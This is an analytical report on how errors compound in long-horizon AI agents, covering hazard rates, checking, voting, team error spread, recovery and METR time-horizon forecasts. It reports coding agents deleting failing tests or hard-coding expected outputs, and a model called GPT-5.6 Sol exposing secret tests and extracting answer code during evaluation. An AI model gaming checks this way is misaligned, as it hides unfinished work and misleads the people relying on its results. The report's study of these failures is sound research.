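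In Mittal's study of long runs by models such as Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. Mittal describes this as a rising hazard rate, but accuracy could also fall this way at a constant hazard rate, because the averages include steps taken after an error and Mittal found that models rarely recovered from one.

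The position of the first error is better evidence, and it doesn't point to a rising hazard rate. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through a run. With a constant hazard rate, the first error in failed runs would also come a third of the way through on average if about 12% of all runs succeeded. That is close to the 10% success rate of Mittal's models on the longest version of the tool-using task.

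### Do agents fail faster than a constant rate predicts?

The largest of these studies, *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), tested ten open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5, on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 runs. The study grouped tasks by how long a person would need: up to five minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and two hours or more.

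Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant failure rate predicts. In their two examples, they count a medium task as twice as long as a short one, and a long task as four times as long. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, so a constant rate predicts 29% on medium ones, but it succeeded on 12%. For Qwen3 30B, a constant rate predicts 33% on long tasks, but it completed 22%.

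Their overall averages don't support the claim. The table compares them with constant-rate predictions, using the same multiples of length and counting a very long task as eight times as long as a short one. One column is calculated from the average success rate on short tasks. The other is the average of separate predictions for the ten models.

| Task group | Observed | Predicted from the overall average | Predicted model by model |
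|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.3% | – | – |
| Medium | 59.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% |
| Long | 50.5% | 33.9% | 45.6% |
| Very long | 52.1% | 11.5% | 29.0% |

Success on medium tasks is close to both predictions. On long and very long tasks it is higher than either, and it doesn't fall between those two groups. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted for them on long tasks, and all ten did on very long ones. The groups also differ by much more than a factor of two in human time. A very long task takes a person at least 24 times as long as a short one, and a constant failure rate would then predict a success rate below 1%.

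Success fell slowly even though two limits in the experiment should have made agents look worse at long tasks than they are. Each run had a maximum number of steps, and it ended if the agent had read more than 120,000 tokens of input. Long tasks are more likely to reach these limits.

A better explanation is that the time a task takes a person was a poor guide to how much work the agents had to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight actions from an agent, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. The share of the work completed fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but for document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

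The gap between the two columns of predictions shows that differences between models can slow the apparent decline, just as differences between tasks can. This may also explain some puzzling figures in Mittal's paper. With an average reliability of 0.61 per step, the product rule gives a 2% chance of completing eight steps, but Mittal projects 42% for eight steps and 24% for a hundred. Averaging separate projections for each model and task can produce numbers like these, because a few nearly perfect combinations keep the average up.

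### Why late steps might go wrong more often

Mistakes that cluster in the same runs raise the success rate above what the product rule predicts, as the example of shops with easy and hard systems showed. Yet Khanal and colleagues attribute their supposed faster decline to correlated errors, where an agent that makes one wrong assumption tends to make more.

Their supporting evidence better fits the explanation that the longer tasks were harder from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones, and errors can't have had much time to build up by then.

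Another possibility is that agents do worse as text accumulates. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that researchers often confuse the number of steps a task requires with the amount of text a model can read at once. Mittal tried to separate the two by giving models the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all in a single message. Success fell fastest with the shortened history. It fell at about the same rate in the other two cases, but was lower overall when everything came in one message.

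Mittal's conclusion that performance drops because of the number of steps, not the length of the text, is too strong, because shortening the history also removed some of the model's earlier work, which it may have needed. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history helped models in their task, where the only part they needed was the current total. Whether a shorter history helps seems to depend on what was removed.

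Late steps may also be harder in themselves. In the shop's job, the joint test depends on every step before it, unlike listing the contents of the old database, which depends on none. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong as tasks grow in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures length by the smallest number of actions that would complete a task, so an agent's wasted actions don't make the task count as longer. They lengthened tasks either by inserting steps that no solution could skip or by joining several tasks into one.

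In one study, researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and used a language model to classify the failures. As tasks became longer, more of the failures came from bad plans and from forgetting earlier instructions. A robot agent could reliably move one block but failed completely when a task needed three such steps in a row. If each step succeeded only 80% of the time, the product rule would still predict success in about half of the attempts. So the longer task must have added some difficulty that the separate steps lacked, such as keeping track of the order.

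The classification is somewhat subjective. On a sample of 40 runs, two human annotators had an agreement score of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's score against the human labels was 0.84. The study shows how the causes of failure differ between short and long tasks, but not when in a run the failures happen.

Selection can hide a rise in the hazard rate. Runs that reach a late step without a mistake are more often on easy tasks, so late steps look safer than they would if every run had reached them. Comparing the same task at several lengths avoids this if the extra steps are no easier than the original ones. Zhao suggests cutting off a long task at different points and running each version many times. Researchers could also insert errors deliberately to separate the effect of self-conditioning from that of difficulty.

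The chains of 16-digit calculations described earlier come close to such a test, with a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Forecasts based on a constant error rate predicted the results well, but most long jobs are less uniform than 16 similar steps.

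## Can checking and repeated attempts stop errors from compounding?

Even a small error rate ruins a long enough job if nobody repairs the errors. Some people conclude that agents will never be reliable on long jobs, while others reply that an error does no lasting harm if the agent repairs it in time. Who is right depends on how many errors the checks catch and whether different checks miss the same ones.

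### The case for a lasting limit

In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, argued against language models on the grounds that their errors compound. These models write one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. This is the product rule applied to tokens instead of subtasks. LeCun concluded that such models cannot be made factual, according to *Objective-Driven AI*, notes on a keynote he gave that year.

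Even with an error rate of 0.1%, the formula would rule out much of what models now do, such as adding more than 2,000 numbers in a single turn, as GPT-5 does.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the usual assumptions behind it: a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. LeCun's slides explicitly included the phrase "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The assumption about recovery is implicit in the definition of $e$. If a model writes a wrong line and then corrects it, the answer never left the set of correct answers, so that line shouldn't count towards $e$. The formula therefore doesn't show how large $e$ is for a model that corrects itself.

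Gorman (2026), in *Out-Of-Distribution Checks*, gives a version for agents that allows for checking. Let $C$ be the chance that the model gets a step right, and $P$ the chance that a check catches an error before it spreads. A step goes wrong only if the model makes an error and the checks miss it, so its reliability is

$$R = 1-(1-C)(1-P).$$

An agent that gets 95% of steps right completes 100 steps without an error 0.6% of the time. If checks catch and fix 90% of its errors, it gets 99.5% of steps right and completes all 100 steps correctly 61% of the time.

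Gorman's main point is that $P$ never reaches 1. Tests catch the errors that somebody thought to test for, and a reviewing model catches the kinds it learned to recognise. Other errors always escape, so the chance of success still falls towards zero as steps are added. With $R = 0.99$, an agent can take only five steps before the chance that everything is right drops below 95%. (Gorman's printed formula for this length is upside down, but the table beside it is correct.)

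Better checks also take more work. Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, argues that going from 90% to 99% reliability is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again. Gorman also notes that coding agents sometimes weaken the checks by deleting failing tests or writing code that just returns the expected result, which lowers $P$ even though every remaining test passes.

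Some errors always escape checking, but that alone doesn't determine how long a job can be. If checks caught 99% of errors instead of 90%, the same agent would complete 100 steps 95% of the time and 1,000 steps 61% of the time. If each further "nine" of reliability took only as much effort as the last, long jobs would be practical, because each equal increase in effort would let the agent take ten times as many steps. Gorman's argument depends on the stronger claim, also made in the article about the wall, that the effort eventually rises exponentially. Gorman calls the overall argument a hypothesis.

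### How repair changes the arithmetic

Miranda suggests replacing LeCun's formula with a model in which a run can return to the right track. Suppose a run on the right track leaves it with probability $e$ at each step, and a run that has gone wrong returns with probability $r$. After $n$ steps, the chance of being on track is

$$\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $r = 0.2$, this levels off at 80%, however long the job is. Miranda proposes testing whether such a curve fits better than an exponential when a model works with a strict checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but reports no results.

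The curve levels off only because every error in the model can always be repaired. An agent that has emailed the wrong customers or deleted the only copy of a file can't undo what it did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a three-state model and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on how readily the agent detects errors and recovers from them.

Suppose each step of an error-free run has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each later step has a 5% chance of permanently ruining the job while the error remains. The table shows the chance that the job ends with no errors.

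| Chance of repairing an error at each step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 53% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 73% | 7% |
| 90% | 83% | 21% |

Repair greatly improves the chance of success at 100 steps, but the exponential decline is visible again at 1,000. LeCun and Gorman are right that the decline is exponential as long as some errors become permanent, but repair can, as their opponents argue, delay it until far beyond the number of steps the task needs.

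Repair works this well only if the steps are small enough to check, someone or something recognises the errors, and repeated attempts don't fail for the same reason.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that comes close to meeting all of these conditions, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves ($2^{20}-1$). Reasoning models that tried to write out whole solutions had failed on puzzles with more than five or six disks.

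The MAKER system makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the system puts both into the next prompt.

MAKER prompts the model for each move repeatedly, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. It also discards any response that is very long or in the wrong format, because these are often signs of errors in the model's reasoning. Error rates were around 1 in 1,000 for short responses but about 1 in 10 for those longer than roughly 700 tokens.

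Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$ above one half, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

If $p$ is 0.99, raising the required lead by one vote divides the error rate by about 99. With a required lead of four votes, the system gets about one move in 100 million wrong and has a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle.

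This takes only about four votes per move on average. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. At $p = 0.99$, a job a hundred times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The votes for a move can run in parallel, so the total time grows only in proportion to the number of moves.

The low cost depends on voting after every move. If each call had to produce many moves, few responses would get every move right, and the system would need far more responses to find a winner. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with $p = 0.99$ and a 95% target for solving the whole puzzle, 100 moves per call would double the cost, and 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

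For the full run, MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason step by step before answering, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most moves needed only three votes, though one took 18 rounds.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting. Under the given strategy, each move has exactly one right answer, so a program can count identical votes without knowing which answer is right. The position fits in a few lines, so each new model call can include all the necessary information. The error rate also did not rise noticeably with the number of disks. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the system only had to carry it out. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how reliably models can execute a plan.

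The shop's payments module is a harder case because two correct versions might share almost no code, so a program can't simply count matching answers. Meyerson and colleagues have begun testing a variant of the method in which agents divide the task themselves and vote on how to divide it, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps.

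### When every voter makes the same mistake

Voting works because independent errors rarely coincide. When a shared weakness makes several parts fail at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose a model gets 5% of steps wrong, and a tenth of those errors come from something all the voters share, such as an ambiguous sentence in their instructions. The other errors are independent, and the majority decides each step. On 0.5% of steps, every voter gives the same wrong answer, which voting can't correct.

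| Voters per step | Wrong steps, all errors independent | Success over 100 steps | Wrong steps, a tenth of errors shared | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 48% | 1.09% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 89% | 0.59% | 56% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 99.7% | 0.50% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 0.5% | 61% |

Voting can't push the error rate below 0.5%, however many voters there are. Success over 100 steps therefore can't exceed 61%. This matches Gorman's example, where a check that catches 90% of errors also leaves 0.5% of steps wrong. Over 1,000 steps, success can't exceed 0.7%.

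Gorman's argument is strongest for errors that no test covers, because running the tests again won't find them. But Gorman treats every missed error as one nobody anticipated, and some are missed by chance. If a check misses errors at random, a second check will catch most of what the first missed, and $P$ can rise from 90% to 99%.

MAKER's perfect run limits how common shared errors could have been in its puzzle. If the model had preferred a wrong answer on even one move in 100,000, the run would have contained about ten errors. Still, the model's first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, especially when the researchers kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models to make errors more independent.

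When answers can't be checked automatically, someone has to pick out the good ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a test of ten leading agents in which extra attempts did not reliably improve results, partly because the agents couldn't tell which of their attempts had worked. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude from their survey that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

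Outside checks can raise success rates substantially. Albayaydh and colleagues report that on a travel-planning test with many constraints, reasoning models alone succeeded about 10% of the time, while the best system that combined them with formal verifiers and critics succeeded about 65% of the time. A program can check whether a trip stays within budget, but many requirements of real jobs are harder to write down.

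### How errors spread in teams of agents

Long jobs often involve several agents that do different work and exchange results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of team, model and task set. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 among the strongest. The tasks included financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Teams and single agents had the same tools and limit on total text.

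In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, one agent directs the others and checks their work. In a decentralized team, the agents debate. A hybrid team uses both central direction and debate. The table gives the average results, with the third column calculated from the second.

| Organisation | Average success | Failures relative to a single agent | "Error amplification" in the agents' records |
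|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The amplification measure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. It does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often, which is impossible because single agents already failed 53% of the time. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks, slightly more than the paper's average success rates imply. In their statistical model, the amplification measure had no significant effect of its own on success, but the data could hardly have isolated its effect because each kind of team had only one value for it.

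According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a team of $n$ agents doing separate subtasks fails at most $n$ times as often as one agent does on one subtask, assuming that each agent fails independently with the same probability and any error ruins the result. If a central agent catches and removes a share $d$ of the errors, the same reasoning lowers the limit to $n(1-d)$ times. A team of four would need a central agent that catches at least three quarters of the errors to be sure of failing no more often than one agent on one subtask.

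The effect of using a team varied much more by type of task than the averages suggest. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions at the same time, centralized teams raised success from 35% to 63%. On Minecraft planning, where each action depends on earlier ones, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, and success fell from 57% with a single agent to 17% with independent teams. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item itself, while a centralized team split the recipe, inventory and crafting work among three agents. Their messages used up part of a fixed text budget and left less for the work itself, so a team with a larger budget might see a smaller drop in success.

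Kim and colleagues also found that teams in which agents checked each other's work made about 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made about 5% more. The independent teams never compared answers, so this result isn't evidence against voting. Mixing stronger and weaker models might make their errors less alike, but it didn't help much. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model, and decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points above them.

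A central agent can also spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error as an infection, which an agent passes to each agent it talks to with probability $\beta$ per round and drops with probability $\delta$. The error spreads at first if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

where $\rho(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who talks to whom. For six agents that all talk to each other, this is 5. If five of them talk only to the sixth, it is about 2.2. With a 10% chance of passing an error along each link, agents in the fully connected team would have to drop errors at a rate above 50% per round to stop the spread, compared with 22% in the centralized team.

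In the experiments, however, errors spread quickly through central agents and more slowly in decentralized teams, so the chance of passing on an error evidently also depends on how the team is organized. Kim and colleagues' centralized teams had fewer factual errors, perhaps because the central agent cross-checked answers before using them. But if that agent accepts a wrong answer and repeats it, the error reaches the whole team.

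### Do agents recover after a wrong turn?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that agents recover from some errors, but not enough to stop them from accumulating. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two sets of tasks that involved using tools over several turns. A stronger model marked the errors and judged whether later steps corrected them. At least one error appeared in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other. Qwen3-8B later repaired 19% of its wrong steps, and it repaired every error in only 14% of the runs that contained errors. In Gorman's formula, a $P$ of 0.19 would raise success over 100 steps from 0.6% to 1.6%.

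*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 1,122 runs that contained a mistake and found that in 69.5% of them, the agent never recovered to solve the task. The agent's written reasoning failed to flag the error in 38.5% of the runs, but the agent carried on without correcting it in 72.6%, so it often noticed a mistake and still didn't fix it. Better error detection would help such an agent only if something also made it stop and repair the damage.

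In software tasks, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, but 3.0% of the time after a correct one. Part of this gap may exist because some tasks are harder and contain more wrong steps throughout. A correct step after a wrong one also doesn't show that the agent recovered, because it may have written sound code based on a faulty design.

Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs with errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. We would expect this if one remaining error is enough to ruin most tasks. But runs with full recovery may also have had easier tasks or fewer errors, so the gap doesn't measure how much recovery itself helped.

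Practice within a run seems to help with similar mistakes. When two errors in the same run were of the same type, agents recovered from the later one 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the types differed. Whether or not this counts as learning, an agent can run a test, see it fail and return to an earlier version without learning anything. Gorman's argument that language models don't learn is therefore not enough to dismiss self-correcting agents, as Gorman does.

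Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves an agent's conversation and working environment together, so that the agent can return to a point before an error and try again with information from the failed attempt. Across several models, it completed more long engineering tasks than the methods they compared it with. Restoring both matters because an agent that restores only its files may repeat the mistakes still in its conversation, while one that restores only its conversation will find changes to files that it has no record of making.

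### Does splitting a plan among fresh agents make things worse?

Checking small steps usually means dividing a job, and MAKER used a fresh call for every move. Stakenborg, who has written about the economics of AI agents, argues that splitting a long plan among agents makes failure more likely. If an agent's hazard rate falls as it works, the start of a task is the riskiest part, and each new agent has to go through it again.

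The example uses a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.7 and a 50% horizon of 40 hours. One agent completes a 160-hour plan 16% of the time. If ten agents each take 16 hours of the work, each has a 69% chance of completing its part, so all ten succeed only $0.694^{10} = 2.6\%$ of the time.

This calculation depends on why the curve flattens. The 0.7 comes from comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths, so it may reflect only a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose that is the whole explanation, and the hazard rate is constant within each task. If all ten parts of the plan are equally hard, the chance that ten agents all succeed is the same as the chance that one agent completes the whole plan, which is 16% on average. Multiplying ten factors of 0.694 assumes instead that each part's difficulty is unrelated to the others', and one agent doing all ten of those parts would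 also succeed only 2.6% of the time. Splitting the plan makes no difference in either case. The apparent drop from 16% to 2.6% comes from comparing a plan whose parts are equally hard with one whose parts vary independently in difficulty.

If the hazard rate rises during a task, as Zhao's tentative estimates suggest, splitting the task among fresh agents helps. Suppose one agent completes a plan 16% of the time, with a shape parameter of 2 within the task. Ten fresh agents, each doing a tenth of the plan, would complete it 83% of the time, provided that starting afresh resets the hazard rate. It might, if the rate rises because the conversation gets longer.

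Even if the hazard rate does fall within a run, the argument leaves out the main reason to split a task, which is that someone can check each part. Under Stakenborg's assumptions, if a perfect check follows each 16-hour part and retries are independent, finishing all ten parts takes about 230 hours of work. Retrying the whole 160-hour plan until it succeeds takes almost 1,000 hours on average.

Fresh agents are at a disadvantage because they have to rediscover what an earlier agent learned over hours in the shop's code, or read it in notes that may leave something out. MAKER avoided this problem because a few lines of text describe the whole state of the puzzle. A fair test would compare single agents with series of fresh agents that use written handovers, giving both the same long jobs, checks and budgets.

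## What does compounding imply for forecasts of longer time horizons?

Under the half-life model, any one agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. The model describes a single agent, so it is consistent with METR's measurements, which show the 50% horizon growing exponentially from older agents to newer ones.

Since halving a constant hazard rate doubles the horizon, going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 takes the same proportional cut in errors as going from one hour to two. METR's latest estimate is that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which requires the hazard rate to fall by about 17.5% a month, or 90% in a year.

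Suppose today's best agent has a horizon of $h_0$ and horizons double every $D$ months. The best agent $d$ months from now will complete a task of length $t$ with probability

$$P = 2^{-(t/h_0)\,2^{-d/D}}.$$

The exponent grows with the length of the task and shrinks over time as the error rate falls. If the error rate on the shop's subtasks starts at 10% and halves every 3.6 months, the chance of getting all 12 right rises from 28% to 54%, 74%, 86% and then 93% over four halvings, which take just over 14 months. Over the same period, the success rate on a single subtask rises only from 90% to 99.4%.

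If the hazard rate falls during a task, doubling the horizon takes a smaller improvement than if the rate were constant. With a shape parameter $k$ of 0.6, cutting the hazard rate by 34% at every point in the task doubles the horizon, and halving the rate more than triples the horizon.

It is less clear why errors should keep falling by a steady proportion. One possible explanation is that longer tasks include more things an agent has to know or work out, and the hazard rate reflects the share it can't yet manage. Suppose that share falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data $N$, so that $\lambda \propto N^{-a}$, and developers multiply their data by $g$ each year. The horizon then grows by a factor of $g^a$ each year. With $a=1$, the horizon would double every 3.6 months if data grew tenfold a year, every six months if it grew fourfold, and every 20 months if it grew by 50%.

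The power law and the value of $a$ are assumptions here, but the mechanism implies that growth in horizons should slow when developers can no longer expand training as fast, even if errors compound as before. Growth should also be slower in fields where practice examples are scarce or hard to mark.

### What would speed up or slow down the growth?

Better recovery could make horizons grow faster than exponentially. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do lasting harm, the effective hazard rate falls from $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-r)$, and the horizon is $1/(1-r)$ times as long as it would be without repair. Raising $r$ from 0 to 10% lengthens the horizon by 11%, but raising it from 80% to 90% doubles it. Steady gains of a few percentage points a year would therefore lengthen the horizon by a larger percentage each year, until $r$ approached the largest share of errors the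 agent could repair.

Better recovery from errors could also explain a shorter doubling time, even if the error rate keeps falling at the same pace. If the error rate halves every seven months and the share of errors that agents fail to fix stays constant, the hazard rate also halves every seven months. If that share starts to halve every seven months too, the horizon doubles every three and a half months.

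A fall in $k$ from one generation of agents to the next would have a similar effect. If three agents each complete 90% of one-hour tasks, the 50% horizon is 6.6 hours for an agent with a $k$ of 1, 23 hours for one with 0.6, and 163 hours for one with 0.37, Hamilton's figure for people. Horizons could therefore grow a great deal with no gain on short tasks. There is little sign of this so far, since Hamilton found no difference in $k$ between more and less capable models.

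An agent's time horizon can't become infinite as long as some errors are permanent, so each doubling of the horizon can't keep taking 10% less time than the one before. If it did, and the first doubling took 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months.

An error floor, the part of the hazard rate that better models don't remove, would slow growth instead. For example, the instructions might leave out something the agent can't find out. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours, and the errors that can't be removed would limit any agent to 400 hours. The table shows how the horizon changes as developers keep halving the removable errors.

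| Times the removable errors have halved | Horizon with no floor (hours) | Horizon with the floor (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 73 |
| 2 | 160 | 123 |
| 3 | 320 | 188 |
| 4 | 640 | 256 |
| 6 | 2,560 | 351 |

The floor would be hard to see early on. The first halving multiplies the horizon by 1.8 instead of 2, which would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 4.2 months. METR's estimates aren't precise enough to show that difference.

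METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR hasn't adopted an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data could produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

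An agent may be able to complete long tasks even if there is a limit on how accurate its individual actions can be. METR cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100. Someone who got one in 200 one-minute steps wrong and never fixed a mistake would have a half-life of about two hours and 20 minutes, meaning they would complete tasks of that length half the time. People finish much longer tasks because they catch many of their mistakes.

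### How fast have horizons grown?

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the longest time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026 but kept the old estimates for the earliest models, and the doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days. For models released since 2023, it was 131 days, or 4.3 months (confidence interval 107 to 161 days). In the update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the old and new tasks together.

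The figures in this sequence cover different periods and tasks, so they don't show a smooth acceleration. In January, METR also calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which is shorter than the November figure.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old collection and 131 days on the new one. The new collection made the trend steeper by lowering the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%, from two hours and 18 minutes to three hours and 34 minutes.

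Some of the growth in time horizons also came between two and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models. Most of the increase from GPT-4's horizon of under four minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's of one hour falls in this range. However, growth didn't slow afterwards. The longest measured horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.6 doublings.

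The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

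If all the human times are off by the same factor, every horizon is off by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error factor that varies with task length would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger experts for harder tasks. If METR had, the human times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and horizons would have grown faster than the estimates show.

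The table gives some of METR's estimates. The last column expresses the width of each confidence interval as the time a horizon would take to grow from the lower end to the upper end if it doubled every 3.6 months.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Width of the interval in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | 6 |
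| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 h 18 min–66 h | 13 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the model was near the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated times for the rest. Noise in those times probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR thinks a correction might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but considers anything from no change to a 60% cut possible.

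Opus 4.6's horizon also depends on a few tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR excluded tasks whose text is public, the horizon fell from 11 hours and 59 minutes to seven hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public optimization problems. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the model was credited with more successes, because failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the curve.

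### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol estimate

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

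METR reported that its time horizon estimate depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating attempts. According to 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the estimate varied from 11.3 to 270 hours, with uncertainty running from 5 to 11,400 hours. Presumably the lower estimate counts cheating as failure and the higher one as success. At the current rate, horizons would take more than 16 months to grow from 11.3 to 270 hours.

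Two ways of scoring the same runs can give such different horizons because 270 hours is far longer than any task in the collection METR used. With METR's logistic curve and a $\beta$ of 0.86, a horizon of 11.3 hours means a 57% success rate on eight-hour tasks, and one of 270 hours means 95%. When the success rate is already high, a small change in it changes the horizon a lot. An agent that passes 90% of eight-hour tasks would have a horizon of 103 hours, and one that passes 95% would have a horizon of 245 hours. The collection has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the difference between 90% and 95% is one or two tasks.

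A forecast built on the higher figure would also wrongly count cheated passes as successes. In a real job, a cheated pass is a silent error, because the output passes the check even though the work hasn't been done.

### How long do higher success rates take to follow?

An agent with a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task is useful if someone can easily tell a good result from a bad one. For work that nobody will check, its owner may want a 99% chance. If horizons double every $D$ months and $k$ stays the same, the horizon at success rate $s$ reaches today's 50% horizon after

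$$\frac{D}{k}\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln s}\right) \text{ months}.$$

For a 99% success rate and $k=1$, the logarithm is 6.1, which is the number of doublings needed to make up a factor of 69. The table gives the delays for $D=3.6$.

| Success rate | $k=1$ | $k=0.6$ | $k=0.37$ | Logistic, $\beta=0.86$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 10 months | 16 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 16 months | 26 months | 13 months |
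| 99% | 22 months | 37 months | 59 months | 28 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 57 months | 92 months | 42 months |

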